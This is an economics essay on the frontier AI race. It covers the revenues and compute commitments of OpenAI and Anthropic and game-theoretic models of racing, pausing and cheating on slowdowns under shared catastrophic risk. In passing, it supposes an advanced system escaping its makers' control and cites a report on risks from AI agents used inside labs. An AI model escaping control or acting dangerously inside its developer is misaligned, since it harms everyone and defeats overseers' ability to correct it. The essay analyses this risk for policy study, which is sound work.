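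Developers respond to each other, so an appendix drops the assumption that they act independently. In the estimated market, a developer that gets 0.3 standard deviations ahead of two equal rivals raises its share from 27% to 46%, while one that falls equally far behind drops to 14%. Because the gain is bigger than the loss, it is attractive to jump ahead or fall back instead of keeping level. The appendix then simulates two developers that decide every month whether to pay for a new release or keep selling the old version.

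| Cost of a release, as a share of annual market revenue | Rivals | Cartel | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

The numbers are releases per developer per year. Rivals release more often than a cartel that maximizes their joint profit, as the contest model would suggest, but less often than the planner. For costs between 1% and 3%, the simulation found no stable outcome for the rivals because each developer's best plan kept changing in response to the other's. In this game, the research frontier advances at a fixed pace regardless of what developers spend. The game therefore provides evidence about how often they should release models, but little about whether they should train larger ones.

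The appendix also uses data from the AI market to consider the spread of open-weight models. Over the period with complete records, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. In the appendix's economic model, a change of that size raises the outside option's share from 19% to 39% and lowers the ratio of business stealing to uncaptured benefit from 0.74 to 0.51. Closed models then lose value faster and customers gain, but developers have less reason to pay for improvements that have become more valuable to everyone else, which is the problem Arrow described.

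### What the leading developers earn and spend

Revenue has grown fast enough to hide a lot of depreciation. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The two have since diverged. Anthropic's IPO filing shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's annualized revenue was reportedly about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20% below its target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*).

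| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $50 billion (November 2026) | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| Spending on computing | About $50 billion (planned for 2026) | Almost $40 billion a year (third-quarter rate, including infrastructure) |
| Operating loss in the latest reported quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

The figure for OpenAI's operating loss comes from *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's because, when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives. Anthropic's loss, however, includes $2 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

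Other companies do most of the hardware spending. The hyperscalers, which run the largest clouds, were on course to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Bogaart and colleagues counted $156.1 billion in the first quarter and projected over $1 trillion for 2027. In *The finances of AI* (June 2026), Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter the capital spending of five such companies would exceed the cash from their operations, forcing them to borrow or use savings. Epoch AI also reports that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Followers that can copy a model have so far earned little of the revenue.

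### Why developers keep paying

The simplest explanation is that each generation of models pays for itself before it becomes obsolete. This fits Anthropic in 2026 quite well. Its growth rates imply revenue of about $16 billion in the first half of the year, almost twice its $8.9 billion computing bill for research and customers combined.

This explanation fits OpenAI badly, and it didn't fit either company in 2025. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion that year and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Among ten closed models for which Zhang and colleagues had rough estimates of the final training run's cost, the median model earned 2.6 times that cost. But in 2025 each company spent more than ten times as much on research computing as on the final runs of the models it released, so models could earn several times the cost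 of their final runs and still not repay the research.

Accounts showing each model's revenue, serving costs and share of research spending would settle much of this question, but no developer publishes them. Another test is whether developers cut their budgets when followers start catching up sooner, as they should if quick profits are their main motive.

Spending may have kept growing partly because the money mostly buys computing capacity, which someone who copies a model can't take. Chips that trained one model can train the next or serve customers. Microsoft and Alphabet write off their servers over six years, and on that schedule the hardware loses value less than a tenth as fast as a model version does. Six years may be optimistic, since Amazon has shortened the assumed life of some of its servers because of the pace of AI development. Copying is hardly a threat to a cloud company,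 because whoever runs the copied model also needs chips.

Because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, they benefit from this only through their contracts. Anthropic's filing lists spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Such contracts are valuable in a shortage but would be a burden if demand fell. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter and told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than computing under long-term deals. Rental prices are therefore a good test of whether shortages explain the long contracts. If a developer kept signing them while prices for used chips collapsed, it would need some other reason.

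That reason could be the hope of a much larger prize later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If so, both V and L in the contest are large, and it is worth losing money on today's models to stay in the race. A prospectus is partly a list of risks, so this passage alone is modest evidence.

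Investors are paying for models that don't exist yet. The IPO valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, while its current models will probably lose most of their market share within months. But revenue had risen 12-fold in a year, so ordinary growth might justify that price even if no developer comes to dominate the market. Budgets would be better evidence than share prices of whether developers expect to dominate. A developer that does should keep its best models and much of its computing for its own research even when customers would pay more for them, and should react more strongly to a rival's research progress than to a drop in sales.

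Finally, some developers or investors may have misjudged the risk. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some players "pull the risk dial too far". In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim took this as a reference to OpenAI and argued that Anthropic had made the opposite mistake by buying too little computing. Both criticisms now have some support, since OpenAI has missed its revenue target and Anthropic has had to buy expensive computing at short notice. But one bad result doesn't show that a company misjudged the risk. Internal forecasts from several years would be better evidence, especially if they were all wrong in the same direction.

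Investors might also have overlooked theft in particular. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so their price after a confirmed theft of its weights would give some evidence. A sharp fall would suggest that investors had thought theft unlikely or hadn't considered it, while a small fall would suggest that they had allowed for it or didn't think it mattered. Other news could make the price change hard to interpret, as it did in Taboga's two cases.

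OpenAI may provide an earlier test. Its revenue has stopped growing, it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and it has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, although Forlini reports that it still has $130 billion. If it makes large new commitments to research computing, quick profits can't be the main reason. Spending under contracts it has already signed would be much weaker evidence, because OpenAI may have to pay for that computing whatever it now believes.

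## Races in which the winner's system may harm everyone

In the contest so far, the worst outcome for a developer is that its rival wins. But many AI researchers also worry that an advanced system could escape its makers' control and harm everyone, including the winner. Suppose the new model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, whichever developer builds it, and that a disaster would leave each developer with a payoff of −900. With V = 100, L = 60 and k = 10 as before, the winner's expected payoff is now 0 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900), and the loser's is −144 (−0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 900).

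The stake is therefore 144, not much less than the 160 without the danger. The stake excludes the cost of the disaster because a developer bears that cost whether it wins or loses. Each developer still spends 25, compared with 36.2 before, and expects to lose 85.

At that level, one more unit of spending raises a developer's own chance of winning by almost one percentage point. Most of that gain comes from a drop in its rival's chance, so the probability that anyone builds the dangerous model rises by less than 0.3 points. Half of the added harm would fall on the rival. Each developer therefore gets the whole benefit of a better chance of winning but bears only part of the added risk. The rest is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on others.

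The danger does make a second outcome possible, in which neither developer spends anything because each expects the other to spend nothing and winning is no longer worth paying for. Without the danger, a developer whose rival had stopped would still spend 21.6. The developers would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. With the danger, they face a coordination problem, in which each wants to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Racing remains a possible outcome as long as the disaster would cost each developer less than about 1,480.

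### Deploying before a rival does

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* builds a whole model around the disaster that drops out. Its players are two states deciding when to deploy AGI. The longer they wait, the more safety research they have done and the likelier the system is to be safe. Let p be the probability that it is safe, V its value if so, D the cost of a disaster to each state, and I the cost of deploying first. The leader gets

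(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

and the follower gets

SpV − (1 − p)D

where S is the follower's share of the value. The disaster term is the same in both lines, so leading is better than following whenever (1 − 2S)pV is greater than I, however large D is.

With p = 0.8, I = 10, D = 500 and S = 0, leading is better than following once V exceeds 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only once V exceeds 137.5. The paper calls the range between them the "suicide region." At V = 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 100, so each state would rather lead. A worse disaster doesn't change this preference. If D is 5,000 and V is still 100, the leader expects to lose 930 and the follower 1,000, and the region extends to V = 1,262.5.

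This result assumes that somebody is about to deploy, because the model treats the rival's acceleration as given and compares leading only with following. If neither state deploys, both get 0, which is better than losing 30. At V = 100, a state that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too, which makes the suicide region a coordination problem. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma just above that region, for V between 137.5 and 262.5. In that range, a state expects to gain by deploying even if its rival would have waited, but the two states together expect to lose.

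The distinction matters for the paper's prediction that "warning shots," limited AI disasters that might frighten states into cooperating, will achieve little. The paper's reason is that a higher estimate of D doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. But suppose V = 200 and a warning shot raises the estimate of D from 500 to 1,000. The expected value of deploying falls from 50 to −50, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. The states might still race, but neither would want to break an agreement that it trusted the other to keep.

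D also matters when states disagree about safety. If a state thinks its own system would be 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, leading reduces its expected loss from a disaster by 50. That is more than the cost of leading, so the state would deploy first even if the system were worth nothing. The people who most fear a disaster may therefore hurry the most, if they also think they are the most careful.

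A larger S weakens the race. In the example, a treaty that gave the follower about 48% of the value would raise the first threshold from 12.5 to 262.5, which is where the two states together start to gain. A follower that could copy the system might get a similar share without a treaty, but each copy could also add to the danger.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose either to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Winning with a safe system is worth 1, losing to a safe system is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. The winner's system is always safe if the winner paused, and safe with probability s = 0.85 if the winner raced. The 15% risk is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

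Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The state prefers to pause when its rival pauses if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1

and prefers to pause even when its rival races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1

B, the advantage gained by racing, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about how much capability superintelligence requires. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table shows one state's expected payoff at three values of C.

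| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 4, each state does better by matching the other. At C = 10, pausing is better even if the rival races.

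A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes pausing easier. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles instead, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races is less sure of winning. However, if one state has a large lead and would win 90% of the time at equal effort, then for C between about 1.0 and 3.7 the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

The model assumes that a pause turns out well. If both states pause, one still wins and its system is certain to be safe, so a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each. A real moratorium might produce no superintelligence. If a moratorium were worth only 0.2 to each state, and a state that broke it were sure to win, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 4.3.

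The second threshold is even less robust. It exists because a state that pauses against a racing rival still has an 18% chance of winning, and would do so safely. Without that chance, the rival's system brings the same 15% risk whether or not the state joins the race, so C cancels out, as D did in the previous model. The case for a joint moratorium is therefore more robust than the case for stopping alone.

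Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of a catastrophe is rising, citing open letters, the founding of government safety institutes, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is evidence of growing concern, but it isn't enough to determine whether any government's C is above 1.6.

### How fast rivals develop

In Gan's model, three labs each choose their speed by deciding how much of their computing to use for capability research during a "takeoff," the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A disaster at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business and one also wins a prize. Arriving a month earlier improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%.

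Going slower reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. But if one lab delays its arrival by a month and the other two don't, the danger falls by only a third as much as it would if all three waited. Racing labs settle at the speed where

m/N = r + κ(N − 1)w/N

Here m is the reduction in cumulative hazard if every lab waits another month, N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and w is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and w = 0.5, the right side is 2.75%, made up of 0.25% for the delay itself and 2.5% for the lower chance of winning the prize. A lab that waits alone gets only a third of m, so it is indifferent to a month's delay when m is 8.25%. If all three labs waited, each would get the full 8.25% and give up only 0.25%, since none would lose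 its place.

| Arrangement | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Race, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption based on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the race carries a 25% chance of disaster instead, the best common rule still reduces it to about 4%. One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less. If it adopts the common rule's 0.06%, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%.

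The case for delay depends on safety research making progress. Without that progress, waiting would only prolong the labs' exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Gan also finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the common rule's pace without any agreement, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would make every lab's system more dangerous. In practice, labs publish late or keep some findings private, which restores part of the reason to race.

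*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also treats safety as a choice. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, the same trade-off as in an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the total toward speed and makes a disaster more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an interview with the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so it may as well try to win. A firm that can credibly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, a more hopeful result than Gan's for a single lab.

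### Deciding when to stop

Fudenberg and Koh study how far rivals develop a technology rather than how fast. Two firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the chance of this at any moment depends on the more advanced of the two technologies.

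Continuing for a moment raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage but also puts all of them at risk. A firm therefore wants to stop, even if its rival's technology stays where it is, once

proportional gain in profit from further development ≤ hazard

In one of their examples, the size of a firm's market is proportional to e^(0.3x), where x is the firm's own technology, and a lead also wins market share. For tied firms, the growing market contributes 0.3 to the left side and the extra share contributes 0.5, so they can keep going until the hazard reaches 0.8. If they could commit to a common stopping point, they would stop at a hazard of 0.3, because neither would gain share from the other.

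Suppose the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. It reaches 0.3 after about 1.0 unit of time and 0.8 after 3.5. Stopping at the earlier point means a 22% chance of disaster, compared with 78% at the later one. A firm whose rival had never left the starting point would stop at about 1.9 units, when the chance of disaster is 44%. No equilibrium in this example ends before then.

The race ends by 3.5 because each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Past that point, either firm can stop knowing that its rival will prefer to follow. If firms notice a stop too late, they could race forever. In another example, with a constant hazard of 1, the average delay would have to exceed 15 units of time for this to happen. A firm must also think that its rival might respond. If it believes the rival is almost certainly a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. But when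 firms see a stop immediately, a chance of about 5% that the rival is rational is enough to avoid that result. These requirements are easy to meet partly because the hazard is extreme, with a 63% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If existing systems remain dangerous, stopping only prevents the hazard from rising further. The right side of the stopping rule then becomes the hazard's growth per unit of time divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. In the example with the growing hazard, that ratio never exceeds 0.4, so tied firms that gain 0.8 from continuing would have no reason to stop at any level of danger. Frontier AI probably has both risks that end with development and risks that persist, since criminals can misuse a finished model long after its developer stops training new ones.

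### Which game the rivals are playing

All of these models contain a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is small compared with what a competitor gains by getting ahead. As the danger grows, it can become stable for all competitors to hold back, if they have a real option to do so. *Strategic Preemption* describes a similar result from a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore partly a claim about how dangerous AI is, and the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that description.

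AI executives' statements don't show which game they are in. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. A developer in either game could sincerely say this. The games differ in whether the developer would secretly continue once the others had stopped.

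If a rival will continue regardless, a state benefits from stopping only if this prevents some danger that the rival would not create anyway, or leaves the state a chance of winning safely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping is never worthwhile if the rival never stops, because the rival's technology alone is enough to cause the disaster. In Gan's model, each lab adds some danger of its own, so it makes sense for a lab to slow down up to a point even if the others don't.

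### Where the models are weakest

Most of these models assume that the race ends when the first competitor finishes its system. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might go on to finish its own. If both systems in their example carried a 15% risk, racing would mean a 28% chance of catastrophe, and a state could reduce this to 15% by staying out. With equal states and W = 1, it would then prefer to stop once C exceeded about 2.8, even if stopping left it no chance of winning. Assuming that the race ends with the first system may therefore understate the appeal of unilateral restraint. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if rivals can also stop and restart, a threat to resume might persuade both to stop early, but it could also keep them racing past the ceiling.

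Most of the models also assume that competitors agree on the risk. They disagree in Roussel and colleagues' example, where a state that thinks C is 1 will race whatever happens. A rival that thinks C is 4 would prefer a joint pause, but its best reply is to race too, so the less worried state decides for both. Similarly, in Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, where crossing an unknown threshold causes a disaster, all players choose the same level of risky activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be equilibria. But adding players makes them less reckless, while Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the opposite. Whether a more crowded industry is more dangerous therefore depends on how the danger arises.

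It is reasonable to treat a state as one player if its government controls its developers, but the United States has several companies racing each other. In Gan's model, the hazard reduction needed to justify a month's delay rises from 5.0% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. A president who preferred a joint pause would still have to restrain every American company in the race. Roussel and colleagues add that American governments face elections every few years, which gives them reason to value short-term results over the national interest.

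Finally, more spending does not necessarily bring faster progress. In Gan's model, halving research compute delays labs by only about four months, and Anthropic has advanced the frontier with fairly small training runs. If spending has little effect on speed, slowing it would reduce the danger less than the models predict, unless larger training runs are dangerous in themselves.

### What this means for compute

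None of the models includes a developer choosing the size of a training run, so they bear on compute only indirectly. In *Strategic Preemption*, compute can enter only through I, the cost of deploying first. If the winner takes everything, raising I moves both edges of the suicide region up by the same amount, so more expensive chips would delay the race without changing the region's width. Once a state had paid for training, little of that cost would remain to deter it from deploying.

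Roussel and colleagues treat compute as part of the capability gap. A leader that buys more compute can pause more safely, but the laggard becomes harder to persuade to join the pause. Two equal states are both willing to pause once C reaches 1.6. If the leader would win 90% of the time, the laggard joins only once C reaches 3.7.

The labs in Gan's model own a stock of computing that doubles every six months regardless of what they do, and they choose only how to use it. Under the common rule, they keep adding chips but use almost all of them to serve customers. After 69 months, the stock would be about 2,900 times as large, so even 0.06% of it would be nearly twice their entire starting stock. This kind of slowdown requires some way to check how the chips are being used, but it doesn't require smaller data centers.

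In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all firms advance at the same fixed speed, so rivalry affects how advanced the final system is. If larger training runs advance the technology, competition raises the size at which developers would be willing to stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also lets firms choose their speed, while safety advances at its own pace.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the clearest warning against simply restricting compute. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of disaster only when the number of firms is above a critical level. With fewer firms, extra compute can reduce the risk because firms spend some of it on safety.

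## What happens when rivals cannot see each other's progress

In the contest so far, each developer knows what the other is spending. Suppose instead that developer 1 thinks its rival is equally likely to have stopped or to be spending 36.2, the usual amount when V = 100, L = 60 and k = 10. Developer 1 then spends 27, compared with the 21.6 it would spend if it knew the rival had stopped. The extra 5.4 is insurance against the chance that the rival is still spending. A rival that has stopped can eliminate this extra spending only by proving that it has stopped.

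Doubt about a rival's spending matters more when both developers would rather stop. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of disaster, a developer that is sure its rival will spend nothing also spends nothing. It starts spending if it thinks there is more than a 34% chance that the rival is secretly spending 25, the amount each spends in that race.

Developers may also not know how good their rivals are. In the version of the contest where somebody always wins and the stake is 160, two equal developers spend 40 each. If one gets four times as much from each dollar, they spend only 25.6 each. If neither knows whether they are equal or which of them has the advantage, and both put the chance that they are equal at 50%, each spends 32.8, halfway between the two. Secrecy doesn't change average spending here, but it makes the developers spend less when they are equal, because neither knows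 that they are, and more when they are unequal.

Average spending changes if developers tend to make the same mistake. A weaker developer that wrongly thinks it is level with its rival will spend 40. If the stronger developer knows it is ahead, it will spend 30 in response, so the total is 70 instead of the 51.2 they would spend if both could see the gap.

### The missile gap

The United States made a similar mistake around 1960, when it overestimated the Soviet missile program. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies had to predict how many intercontinental missiles it would build, with little direct evidence. In their National Intelligence Estimate of February 1960, they predicted 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. By September 1961, the agencies had photographs from the first spy satellites and put the number of launchers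 at 10 to 25. The Soviet Union probably had about four. The United States had dozens, as Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced that October.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. A weak competitor can bluff like this only if others can't check its claims.

It is harder to say how much the mistake affected the American buildup. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and his administration sped up its missile programs in 1961. But his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters that February that he saw no gap. The buildup continued anyway, and the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967, so the overestimate explains the early alarm better than the size of the buildup.

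Fear of a German atomic bomb had a similar effect during the Second World War. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that Albert Einstein later regretted his part in starting the American project. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

### When knowing more is dangerous

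These cases suggest that rivals should show each other their progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a model in which teams can trade safety for speed.

In this model, each of n teams has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team can raise its x − s by at most 1 by dropping all its precautions, so capability matters more than recklessness when μ is high.

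**No information.** If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to another team's working AI. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

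s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this is more than 1.

**Private information.** If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take bigger risks, but the strongest team always wins, so the winner is reckless only when every team happens to be weak.

When every team's capability is public information, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best two teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to accept a safety level just below s − Δ. This is worthwhile if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, the runner-up's payoff from letting the leader win. The leader therefore cuts its safety to Δ/e, where the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

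The table shows the overall chance of disaster with two teams.

| Enmity and range of capability | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that can't tell whether the race is close can't tell when cutting corners would be worthwhile. Private information is often safer than public information because it creates danger only when every team is weak. As μ grows, the chance of that falls much faster than the chance of a close finish between the best two teams, which is the danger under public information. When enmity and μ are both low, however, public information can be safer.

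A developer that hides its results from rivals still knows them itself, so secrecy makes information private but doesn't leave developers completely ignorant. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now have better forecasts. Kaplan notes, for instance, that a model's pretraining results can predict how strong it will be afterwards. The choice today is therefore between private and public information, and Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't show that either is better in general.

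Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their model, two states compete, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The parameter m is the race's "decisiveness." A state that is half a unit ahead wins 73% of the time if m = 2 and 88% if m = 4. If m is infinite, it always wins, as in the older model.

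More decisive races, those with a higher m, are usually more dangerous. With no information, maximum enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if m is infinite, about 25% if m = 4, and zero if m = 2. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners on safety doesn't raise the chance of winning enough to justify the risk.

Luck also changes the conclusion about openness. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart, and cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, so the warning from Armstrong and colleagues applies mainly to races of that kind.

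It isn't clear how decisive the frontier AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a new version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when developers must search through many ideas for one that works. A race to scale up a known training recipe would then be more decisive than a race to find better algorithms. If most recent gains have come from algorithms, as Kaplan believes, openness is probably safer than the 2013 model suggests. But nobody has measured decisiveness (m), and a developer might move from searching to scaling once it finds something that works.

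### Cheating on a slowdown

In both models, competitors choose a safety level once and can't react to each other later. In practice, a developer might hold back only because it expects its rival to speed up if it doesn't. This deterrent works only if the rival can see what the developer is doing. Fudenberg and Koh study this problem in their second paper on AI races, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

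In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose how fast to develop their technology, from a speed of 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced technology in use is ahead of safety research, so the firms avoid all risk if both advance at speed g, which is called pacing. A firm's profit grows with its own technology at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β.

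Each firm keeps a new model internal for a time L before deploying it. Until then, the rival can't see the model, and the model earns no money and creates no danger. A firm that secretly switches to full speed therefore has a lead of L(1 − g) by the time its rival finds out. The rival can then switch to full speed too, but it can't go any faster, so it never closes the gap. The cheater keeps the extra profit until a disaster ends the game.

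Whether the threat of a race can deter such cheating depends on how dangerous the race would be. Suppose α = 1, β = 0.8, g = 0.5, the discount rate is 0.3, and the hazard is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. (These numbers are invented, and all rates are per year.) The paper's formulas then give the longest lag at which pacing can last.

| Annual hazard when ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows pacing |
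|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | None |
| 0.15 | 7 months |
| 0.2 | 14 months |
| 0.3 | 30 months |
| 0.5 or more | Any |

A hazard of 0.2 means an 18% chance of disaster within a year. If the hazard is below 0.1, a firm does better by racing even when the firms can see each other perfectly. If it is 0.5 or more, a firm has no reason to cheat, however long it could hide it. Between these limits, transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because a firm that expects its rival to race still does best by racing.

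This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that public information can be dangerous. Two developers who learn that they are level might cut corners if each decides only once. If they can keep watching each other, knowing that they are level lets each hold back without fearing that the other will pull ahead unnoticed.

The assumption that internal models do nothing until deployment is unrealistic. Developers use their unreleased models for research, so a cheater's hidden lead could grow faster than the formula allows. Internal models can also be dangerous, which would make cheating riskier for the cheater. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this kind of danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

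### How much developers hide

Two developers recently disclosed the pretraining loss of their unreleased models. Pretraining loss reflects how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. Pachocki measured them all on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

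Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. By this measure, if OpenAI keeps a model private for four months, it now hides as much progress as it would have hidden in 28 months before.

Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, which included its three internal models from August to November. 机器之心 reports that the newest of them scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, in overall capability, so anyone judging Anthropic by its products would have underestimated it. But the dates don't give a precise value for L, because Anthropic may never have meant to release some of these models.

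Rivals can't reliably judge each other's progress by counting chips, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also can't tell who is ahead by comparing the two loss curves. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that loss is an average per token and that Anthropic's models split the same text into more tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 800 on a passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their average losses are 0.8 and 0.64 even though they predict the passage equally well.

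Pretraining loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that this loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously in those nearly three years. A rival that saw only the loss would have thought OpenAI was making almost no progress.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 came closer to what a rival would want to know, which is how fast capabilities were advancing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate was about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's redactions hid most of the key evidence, but METR could say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It noted that some redactions were hard even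 to describe without revealing what they concealed.

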